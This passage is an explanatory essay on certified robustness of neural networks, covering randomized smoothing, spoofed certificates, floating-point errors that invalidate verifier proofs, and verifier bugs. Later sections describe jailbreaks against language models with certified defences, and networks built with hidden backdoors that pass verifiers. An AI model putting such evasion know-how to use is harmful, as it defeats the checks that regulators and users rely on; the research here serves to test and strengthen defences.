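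Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it. It runs $f$ on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then on 100,000 new copies to count how often that label appears. From the count it computes a lower bound on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only about $3.8\sigma$.

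Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about $f$, because for every change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same $p$ has a smoothed version that changes its label. The shape of the ball therefore comes from the Gaussian noise and does not depend on which changes people notice.

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier $g$, so a company that certifies $g$ and then deploys the faster base classifier $f$ has no guarantee. A deployed version of $g$ also has to estimate the vote from a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just inside the certified radius and make the vote so close that the system usually abstains. The theorem still holds, but the user gets no answer. The theorem also ignores floating-point rounding.

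### Images without a certificate

Each certificate covers the ball around one image. Researchers summarise certificates across a test set as certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1.

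Progress since then has been uneven. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no sampling and instead builds a network in which the gap between any two scores can change by at most a fixed $K$ per unit of distance. If the winning score leads by $m$, no change shorter than $m/K$ can overturn it. The largest network, with two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for radius 1 reaches 22.4%, below the 2019 figure for smoothing, although its certificates have no chance of sampling error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a 512-million-parameter version classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42.

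Smoothing has improved too, mainly because developers now remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, which lets them use a classifier that has never seen noisy images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found that the cleaned images can differ considerably from the originals, which lowers accuracy, so they trained the classifier to tolerate the difference (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 56.08% for smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. By comparison, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from an uncertified classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of ImageNet's validation images.

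Many images have no certificate because nobody has computed one. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and certified 500 of them. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* used 250 photographs. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one set of test problems in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, makes the same complaint about exact verifiers, arguing that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

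A deployed system must repeat this computation for every image it receives. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network to one by using a test calibrated on a sample of images. The resulting guarantee is weaker. On average, the test approves at most 5% of future images whose label an attacker has changed, but the rate can be higher for a particular class of images. The test also certifies fewer images, 56.11% instead of 70.06%.

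### Changes that look small and are large in the norm

An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Brightening all of them by one step out of 255 makes no visible difference, but it moves the photograph an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.52, which is outside the certified radius of 1.16 in the example above. Small camera movements produce much larger distances. Suppose the left half of a picture is black and the right half white. Sliding the picture sideways by one pixel changes a column of 224 pixels from one colour to the other, a distance of about 26.

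The attacker can exploit this by measuring the size of a change in a different norm. Cullen and colleagues calculate how much of one norm's ball a certificate in another norm covers. For an $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ and an image of $d$ numbers, the certificate covers changes to every pixel only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$. With a radius of 1.16, that limit is about 0.003, less than one step of brightness. A sticker on a road sign is also outside most $\ell_2$ certificates, because it changes a few pixels by a large amount.

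### Certificates for wrong labels

A stable label can be wrong even if nobody has attacked the image, as with the classifier that gives everything the same label. Zargarbashi and colleagues report smoothing results in which 70.06% of images received a certificate but only 56.08% received one for the correct label. About one certificate in five was therefore for a wrong label, and a user who has only the image and its certificate cannot tell which ones.

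An attacker can produce such cases on purpose. The system computes its certificate around the image it receives, which the attacker may already have altered. If the alteration was smaller than the certified radius, the original image lies inside the ball around the altered one, so the two have the same label. An attacker who makes a larger change can look for an image well inside the region that the classifier assigns to a wrong label.

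In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built such an attack against smoothing. They made 400 noisy copies of an image and searched for one change that would give as many copies as possible the same wrong label. To keep the result natural, they penalised changes that were patchy, shifted the average colour or treated the red, green and blue channels differently. The resulting change was typically a smooth pattern of light and shade. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate with a large radius. The researchers call these certificates "spoofed", although they acknowledge that each certificate's claim is still true.

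On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the spoofed certificates had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for ordinary images, so a user who trusted images with larger radii would have preferred the spoofed ones. On ImageNet at the same noise level, however, the spoofed radii averaged 0.38 and the ordinary ones 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks with $\ell_\infty$ certificates of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These networks misclassified and certified about 33% of the attack images, and correctly classified and certified about 28% of ordinary images.

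Cullen and colleagues conclude that only a missing certificate is a reliable signal. They also warn against showing certificates to outsiders, because an attacker can use a certificate to avoid searching a region that contains no adversarial examples.

### A different digit inside the ball

A certified classifier can also be wrong inside the ball. If a small change alters an image's true label, the classifier will be wrong because its prediction stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example with MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. A classifier that first turns every pixel darker than mid-grey black and every other pixel white is very robust, because most small changes to the pixels then have no effect. But someone can draw a 1 and a 4 that look quite different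 to a person and become identical after this step.

The same team studied the two concentric spheres from the experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, using a classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Changing only those ten coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, but the classifier will still place it on the inner sphere.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested whether this happens with a certified network. For each of 100 random MNIST digits, they searched for a similar-looking image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the original to look more like that image, without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered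 digits. The team counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

| Altered digits | Largest change to a pixel | Share with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Confusing originals cannot explain these results, since all the participants agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

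The team then tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that a program had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but its label matched what people now saw only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched what people saw 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

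The proof is correct, but it is a mistake to treat the original label as the right answer throughout the ball. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy in the usual way, as the proportion of a validation set for which a verifier proves robustness within the ball. This definition does not require the true label to stay the same there. That is an unstated assumption, and the altered digits expose it, as the cylinder exposed the hidden lemmas in Cauchy's proof.

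Lakatos's remedy would be to add the missing condition to the theorem, which is that the radius must be smaller than the smallest change that gives the image a new true label. Tramèr and colleagues call the size of this change $\varepsilon^*(x)$. It varies from image to image, since some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other, and finding it requires human judgement. The radius also has an upper limit that needs no experiment to establish. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, the ball around every digit contains a uniform mid-grey square, so no classifier can be certified at that radius for both a 3 and a 7, because it would have to give the square both labels.

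Even the right radius would not solve everything, because a change that is smaller in norm can alter an image's meaning more than a larger one. The 2019 team altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. One change was almost invisible and had an $\ell_2$ size of 24.3, while the other removed the ball, leaving a strawberry, and had a size of 23.2. Any radius large enough to cover the invisible change therefore also covers the removal of the ball, and a radius below 23.2 covers neither. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure of similarity to replace the norm is as hard as the original task. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another, so a program could classify new images without error by giving each the label of the nearest among one labelled example of each kind.

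A network can be too stable and still do well in tests. Tramèr and colleagues show how with a simplified dataset in which one feature, with values of $\pm 1/2$, determines the true label. A second feature, with values of $\pm 1$, usually agrees with it, but only because someone has removed the untidy examples. A classifier that reads just the second feature scores well, and its prediction stays the same under any change of up to 0.99, even though a change of slightly over 1/2 to the first feature reverses the true label. MNIST is similarly tidy because every digit has been centred and straightened. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

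The severity of the problem depends on the radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still uses 0.3 as a standard test radius on MNIST, and at that radius 21% of the digits altered by a program changed their label. The paper's radii for colour photographs are at most 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which changes of 25/255, about three times as large, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, their example of a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple has an $\ell_2$ size of 19, far beyond today's certificates. The published evidence therefore mostly concerns handwritten digits. But the problem will grow if researchers certify larger balls and keep counting every increase as an improvement.

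### The norm ball as a first test

Defenders of norm-ball certificates can reply that the theorem explicitly states the radius and the norm. A classifier that changes its label when each pixel changes by one step will also fail against an attacker who can do that and more, so robustness to such small changes is necessary even if it is not enough. Jacobsen and colleagues, despite their criticism, call robustness within a norm ball "a useful benchmark task". A precise definition has also made it possible to compare methods and find out which defences fail.

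This seems right as long as the radius is small enough that the true label stays the same. The reply is weaker as a defence of how people describe the results. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but reject the argument that only experts currently use certificates, because experts pass on their conclusions to people who do not know the limits. A rotated image that fools a certified classifier is a real failure outside the stated domain, and it would be monster-barring to declare that it is not a true adversarial example.

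Zargarbashi and colleagues disclose their assumptions about the attacker more fully. Their attacker knows the network's parameters and the original image, but cannot control how the system runs and does not know what random noise the system will draw. A user can check each of these assumptions against the actual system.

### Patches, meanings and prompts

Researchers have also extended certificates to changes that a small norm ball excludes. *CertMask* (2025) allows an attacker to put any square patch on an ImageNet photograph, up to a chosen limit of between 1% and 3% of the pixels. Methods of this type hide parts of the image in turn, so that at least one mask covers the patch wherever it is, and compare the resulting labels.

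The main difficulty is that ordinary networks cannot recognise partly hidden objects. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied an existing masking method to two networks, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. The method certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs. After the same networks were trained on masked images, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%. The test used 2,000 of the 12,630 available images, and each image tested took 666 runs. All the patches were digital, so real stickers on real signs remain untested.

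*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) adapts smoothing to rotation and scaling by adding noise to pixel positions as well as brightness. It uses the resulting certificates for a program that checks images for watermarks. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the permitted change in words, then calculates how far an image can move in that direction before its label changes. Earlier methods described such changes using the internal variables of an image generator. These certificates cover changes that people care about, but they depend on the model or generator representing those changes correctly. If it didn't, the proof would still be valid but wouldn't cover the real change.

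For language models, the usual threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers have forbidden. Some jailbreaks work by adding a string of odd characters to a request. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeds. If each copy is safe with probability $\alpha$, adding up the cases in which at least half of the copies are safe gives the probability that the vote is safe:

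$$\sum_{j \ge N/2} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

With nine copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is about 98%. But with $\alpha = 0.4$ it is only 27%, so voting makes matters worse.

To calculate $\alpha$, the theorem assumes that the added string is "$k$-unstable", which means that the attack fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. An attacker's string may not meet this condition, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks do not always behave this way. It instead assumes that the changed string still has a small probability of success, which it estimates from observed attacks. This condition is easier to satisfy, but the estimates come from models with seven billion parameters and may not apply to other models or to untried attacks.

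In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead limit the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that the attacker can change. They treat the structural part of the prompt as fixed and certify an $\ell_0$ ball around the rest. In tests on Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model remained useful on 94.1% of harmless requests. An attacker can still leave the ball by rewriting the whole request. Meaning is also easier to change inside the ball than it is with photographs, since replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in a question about mixing household chemicals changes the correct answer but may change only one token.

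## Verified networks and the arithmetic of real computers

Unlike randomized smoothing, which treats a network as a black box, most other verifiers use the network's weights to compute bounds on its output over a ball of inputs. Their proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds its results, and researchers have found many certificates that fail for this reason.

### Bounding the output of a network

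The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The ReLU operation, $\max(0, \cdot)$, turns negative numbers into zero. Let $y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$ be the correct label's score minus the score of the only other label, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are ReLU outputs. The label is safe wherever $y > 0$. If $x$ can be anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$ and $1.5$. The verifier must return "unknown" because this range includes negative numbers.

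In fact $h_1 + h_2 = |x|$, and $y$ never falls below 0.5. The range came out too wide because the calculation ignored that both neurons depend on the same $x$ and can't both equal 1.

Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each neuron with a straight line in $x$. Here $h_1 \le (1+x)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$, so $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$ and $y \ge 0.5$. Branch and bound splits the inputs into smaller ranges and bounds $y$ on each one. One neuron is zero when $x$ is negative and the other when $x$ is positive, so after splitting at $x = 0$, interval propagation gives $y \ge 0.5$ on both halves. Integer programming gives each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if off, and a general-purpose solver looks for the smallest possible $y$.

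A verifier that uses branch and bound or integer programming is complete, meaning that it can in principle settle every case. But a network with $n$ hidden neurons has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, so the search can take far too long.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A double-precision number holds 53 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to $2^{53}$ fits, but just above that only even numbers do. $2^{53} + 1$ is therefore rounded to $2^{53}$, so $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes to 0 or 1 depending on the order of operations. The result can also depend on the number format. Computed from left to right, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision, which has 24 binary digits, and 1 in double precision.

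Each neuron adds up many products, often hundreds, and the person who trained the network rarely chooses the order. The order depends on the software library, the processor and how many images the machine handles at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. Because rounding makes the sum depend on the order, one set of weights defines many slightly different functions.

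Rounding can invalidate a certificate in two ways. The verifier's own rounding errors may lead it to certify a claim that is false even for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. The claim may also be true in exact arithmetic but false for the program that runs, because that program rounds its results. More careful arithmetic in the verifier removes only the first kind of error.

### Failures at the edge of a certificate

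Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for adversarial examples inside balls that MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming, had certified as safe. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and ran each with five standard routines that perform the same calculation in different ways. For each network, they took 32 images, darkened each one until the verifier only just certified it, and searched for a tiny change that would alter the label.

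They succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and routine, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. One routine, which runs faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Darkening the images put them unusually close to the point where the certificate fails. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images instead. They started with linear classifiers, which divide the space of images by a flat boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The certified radius is then simply the distance to the boundary,

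$$R = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|},$$

and with exact arithmetic no attack inside it could succeed. The team trained 45 such classifiers, one for each pair of MNIST digits, and found adversarial examples within the computed radius for up to 23.24% of a classifier's test images. They also tested an ordinary neural network with 100 hidden neurons. They first found adversarial examples for 9,671 images, then asked a verifier based on integer programming whether the network was safe at those distances. It wrongly certified 1,531 of them, or 15.83%.

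The length of a change is itself a rounded calculation, and both rates count a change as inside the radius if ordinary software computes its length as inside. When Jin and colleagues used a rigorous upper limit on the length instead, the highest rate for the linear classifiers fell from 23.24% to 0.16%, and 34 of the 45 classifiers showed no failures. They tested the neural networks only under the looser rule. Much of the 23.24% may therefore come from errors in measuring the change, but the remaining 0.16% contradicts the certificate even under the rigorous limit.

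Loose bounds give a verifier some protection against such attacks. CROWN, a verifier based on linear relaxation, certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions. This protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard could design the network as well as the input.

### Networks designed to pass

An attacker might well control the network, since a company that wants a safety certificate supplies the network that the authority examines. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) hid a backdoor in an MNIST network that made it mislabel any image containing a particular pattern. The pattern was small enough to fit inside the certified ball around every test image, so an attack could succeed on 100% of the images. The verifier MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

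Randomized smoothing is also vulnerable to floating-point error. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2023) constructed a classifier of single numbers for which the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around one point, although a point about 0.8 away has a different label. They also constructed a classifier for CIFAR-10 images, which they had sorted into two classes. The procedure certifies a radius of 3 around each of 1,000 test images, but every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

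The proof of the smoothing theorem assumes that the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap, so that a vote taken at one image is evidence about the vote at the other. They do overlap with real numbers, but on a computer, rounding leaves traces of the original pixel value in the last digits of the noisy one. Voráček and Hein show that for a CIFAR-10 image in which at least half of the 3,072 values are above 4/255, there is another image, at most 2/255 away in every value, whose cloud hardly overlaps with the first. A noisy copy of one image has at most about a $2 \times 10^{-7}$ chance of being a possible noisy copy of the other. Without assumptions about the classifier, 100,000 votes at the first image are therefore almost no evidence about the vote at the second.

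They compare the danger to the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions only during them. They found little sign of the problem in networks that nobody had tampered with. On one set of CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between the usual certificates and their corrected ones. This is reassuring when developers are honest, but a certificate that depends on their honesty is of limited use to a regulator.

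### Theoretical and practical soundness

By 2025 several verifiers took care to round in the safe direction, which answered the complaint about their own arithmetic. Szász and colleagues showed that this isn't enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the network on real numbers, and practically sound if they are correct for everything the deployed network might output. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the environment, which includes the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware and the possible orders of addition. Let $r(x; \mathcal{E})$ be the set of outputs that the network has some chance of producing there on input $x$. Practical soundness requires a proof that

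$$\forall x \in D_{\mathcal{E}},\ \forall z \in r(x; \mathcal{E}),\quad z \ge 0,$$

where $D_{\mathcal{E}}$ contains the inputs in the ball that the machine can represent.

Their theoretical results concern the simplest case, a sum of fixed numbers. If a verifier adds the numbers in some order, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up at each step, the resulting interval always contains the exact sum. It also contains the machine's answer if the machine adds in the same order, but it may not if the machine uses a different order. For example, when the numbers are 1, 1 and $2^{53}$, a verifier that adds the two ones first gets exactly $2^{53} + 2$ without rounding, so its interval contains only that number. A machine that starts with $2^{53}$ rounds away each 1 and ends with $2^{53}$, which is outside that interval.

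The verifier would be safe if it could find the orders that give the lowest and highest totals, but simple rules do not find them. For example, adding the largest number first does not always give the lowest total. With $2^{53}$ and three copies of 1.25, that order gives $2^{53} + 6$, whereas starting with the small numbers gives $2^{53} + 4$. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, in which case there is probably no efficient method. Linear relaxation does not help, because for a sum of constants it reduces to the same interval calculation. Some verifiers widen each interval to allow for rounding, but a slightly longer sum defeats those too.

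To test real verifiers, they modified an MNIST network so that it misbehaves in some environments and not in others, whatever image it receives. In two versions, the behavior depends on the number format, and each labels 98.11% of test images correctly in one format, single or double precision, and 0.11% in the other. In three more versions, it depends on the order of addition. They ran these three in eight environments that differed in software library, processor and the number of images processed together. On the same graphics processor, one network scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in tens.

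The team then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 images each. For the number format, they always used the version that misbehaves in a format the verifier does not use.

| Trigger of the hidden behaviour | Environments where it appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
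| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

All ten configurations therefore missed the hidden behaviour in two kinds of network, but the evidence is stronger for the first. Single and double precision are both in everyday use, so the failure in the first row could happen to anyone who verifies in one and deploys in the other. The hidden behaviour in the last row never appeared in any environment the team tried, so that failure remains only a possibility. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover every order a complex system might use, because listing those orders is very hard. This is a fair demand on anything that claims to be a proof.

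They also discount the four successes in the third row because no theorem guarantees them, and attribute them to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wide enough.

### Writing the arithmetic into the theorem

Certificates from verifiers that analyse the weights share a hidden lemma, that the deployed program computes the function in the theorem. The quickest response is to leave a margin, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the margin, and Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that had adversarial examples within its radius even after they subtracted 0.1 from it. Zombori and colleagues suggest changing each weight at random by about one part in a billion, which leaves accuracy intact. This either disables their backdoor permanently or lets the verifier detect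 it on most images, but they expect other attacks to get round this defence. Both remedies are exception-barring, since they avoid the known failures without stating what the proof needs. The repairs below make the arithmetic a condition of the theorem, as lemma-incorporation requires.

**Rounded interval arithmetic.** Jin and colleagues compute the certified radius as an interval, always round its lower end down, and report that lower end. They prove that this is sound if every operation in the formula has a version that rounds this way. On random linear classifiers, their attack succeeded about half the time under the looser rule and never under this one. The method replaces every number with a pair and slightly shrinks the certified radius. For a whole network, it also assumes that the deployed program uses the same number format and order of addition as the verifier. A faster routine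 or a less precise chip can break this assumption, so Jia and Rinard ask developers of verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

A verifier that computes with exact fractions would avoid rounding, but its certificate would hold only for a network that also runs on exact fractions. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.

**Fixed-point networks.** A fixed-point number is a whole number of equal steps, such as hundredths. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the format. Jia and Rinard describe a version that tolerates some error. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, each exact result is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the machine's error is at most $E$, and $s_0 s_1 > 2E$, rounding the machine's answer to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. $E$ must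 be a true upper limit, but it can be a very loose one. The main drawback is that the coarser network is a different network, so developers have to train and verify it again, using less-studied methods.

Voráček and Hein use the same idea to repair smoothing. Image pixels are already whole numbers from 0 to 255, so their procedure draws each noisy pixel directly as a whole number, with exactly the right probabilities, instead of adding noise and rounding. In their one-number example, it correctly certifies a radius of 0.6. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if all images share the same noise, and 31.70 seconds if each gets its own. Each certificate is still valid with shared noise, but if one fails by chance, others are more likely to fail too. The method newly assumes that the inputs come in fixed steps and that the computer has a source of fair coin tosses. Rounding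 inside the network no longer matters, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier whose answers do not depend on earlier inputs.

**Deterministic execution.** If the deployed program always adds in one known order, interval propagation in that order is practically sound. Szász and colleagues consider strong assumptions of this kind unavoidable, because covering every environment would take too much computation. Fixing the order gives up some of the speed of parallel hardware. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations run by others, notes that reproducible software libraries and exact replay carry a "non-trivial performance and engineering cost". The certificate also applies to only one environment, so a new processor, a software update or a different batch size could invalidate it.

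The user must also be sure that the verifier and the deployed program start from the same network. Developers usually convert a network between several file formats before verifying it, and *TorchLean* (2026) warns that each conversion can change what the network computes. *TorchLean* instead defines the network once, in the proof language Lean, and uses that definition for both running and verifying it.

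**Rounding bounds for Lipschitz certificates.** Certificates like those of LipNeXt rely on a Lipschitz constant $L$, a fixed limit on how fast a label's lead can change as the input changes. A label with a lead of $m$ is safe within a distance $\varepsilon$ whenever $m > L\varepsilon$. Because $L$ applies to all inputs, it overstates the sensitivity near most of them, and this slack might absorb the rounding errors.

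Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that Murray and two colleagues had published the year before. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof, but it assumes that the network runs on real numbers. Murray found false certificates for all three of its original test networks. The falsely certified radii were far too small to matter in single precision, but some were large enough to matter in 16-bit formats.

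The repaired theorem follows the rounding error through the network. If $D_{\ell-1}$ limits the error after layer $\ell - 1$, then

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell$$

limits it after layer $\ell$, where $\alpha_\ell$ is the most that the layer can amplify earlier errors and $\beta_\ell$ is the new error that it adds. The recursion starts from $D_0 = 0$, because the input is exact. Its result gives a limit $E_{\text{ctr}}$ on the error in the lead at the image itself, and another, $E_{\text{ball}}$, for every other image in the ball. The condition for a certificate becomes

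$$\hat m - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0,$$

where $\hat m$ is the lead that the machine actually computes. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had constructed, and it takes about a millisecond per image once it has analysed the weights. The cost is in the number of images that it can still certify in single precision:

| Test images | Radius | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding |
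|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% |

Voráček and Hein had predicted that rounding errors in networks of this type would be very small. The tiny radii of Murray's single-precision counterexamples fit that prediction, so the large drop on CIFAR-10 is probably due to a pessimistic provable limit. In a variant of the method, a developer also runs the network in double precision before deployment and measures the error at each test image, instead of assuming the worst. The drop is then smaller, which supports this explanation: the share of CIFAR-10 images that the network labels correctly and the method certifies falls from 35.95% to 25.57%.

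The theorem now specifies the arithmetic it assumes. It covers fully connected networks with ReLU neurons, on machines that round to the nearest number and handle very small numbers in the standard way. It also requires that no number exceed the format's range, which the certifier checks. It does not cover the fused operations and specialised chips that many deployed systems use. Rounding does the most harm at low precision, but in the 16-bit format that Murray tested in full, the method certified none of the ordinary test images.

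## Errors in the checker and in the statement checked

Even when a theorem describes the arithmetic correctly, the program that checks its proof may have a bug, or the formal statement may differ from what readers think it means. The trusted base of a machine-checked proof is the software, hardware and definitions that must be correct for the proof to support the intended claim.

Most neural-network verifiers return a verdict without a proof, so the user has to trust the whole program and any outside solver it calls. Zhou and colleagues mention verifiers that also write out a proof for another program to check, but each method of producing these proofs works with only one verifier.

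Mathematicians use proof assistants, which have a smaller trusted base. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes too many steps to do by hand, so people use software such as Lean. Lean passes every finished proof to a kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects it. If a mistake elsewhere in Lean produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it.

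### Verifiers that certified planted errors

Competition organisers used to test neural-network verifiers mainly by comparing their answers. If one verifier certified a network and another found a counterexample, the certificate was wrong. This comparison could not catch false certificates on the hardest problems, where no verifier found a counterexample and nobody knew the right answer. In the 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou falsely reported success on a whole set of image-network problems proposed by a rival team.

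Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench so that the right answer would be known. For each of 26 small networks, they generated random inputs with random labels and, for ten of those inputs, picked a point near the edge of the surrounding ball. They trained the network on two conflicting goals, mislabeling the chosen points and resisting attacks on every input. To keep the planted errors hard to find, they stopped applying the first goal once the wrong label's score was 0.01 ahead. For the second goal, they trained on attacks from the latest 300 rounds together, because a network that learned to resist a new attack often became vulnerable to old ones again.

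After training, they searched each ball with much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. They discarded the planted error wherever an attack succeeded, which left 206 of 260. In the two networks they examined more closely, moving a planted point by less than 0.001 on average restored the right label. Each network also came with ten ordinary inputs, so that developers could not assume every certificate was false.

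Three of the four verifiers they tested certified balls that contained a planted error:

| Verifier | Networks affected | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling | 7 or 10 out of 10, depending on settings |
| NeuralSAT | The same two | 4 or 10 out of 10, depending on settings |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh neurons and two vision transformers | 29 out of 30 |

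An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values in the window at each position. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both relied on a software library written as if the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Comparing the two verifiers might not have exposed the error, since both could give the same wrong answer. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

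The fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no false claims, and none of the four made any on the other 21 networks. This is only weak evidence that they are sound elsewhere, because the networks take at most 75 numbers as input and a planted error exposes a bug only if the verifier certifies the ball.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (ICML 2026) constructs problems whose correct answers are known in advance from a mathematical derivation. If a network is provably robust, any counterexample that a verifier reports must be wrong. The tests exposed one implementation bug in popular verifiers and several concerns about numerical tolerances, the small differences between numbers that a program ignores.

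### The Collatz "disproof" and other kernel bugs

For many years, people found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel or in the independent programs that recheck its proofs. They found more in 2026, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the change to AI models, which had become very good at finding them. The same happened with other proof assistants, and searches with AI found seven soundness bugs in the kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq).

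On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible.

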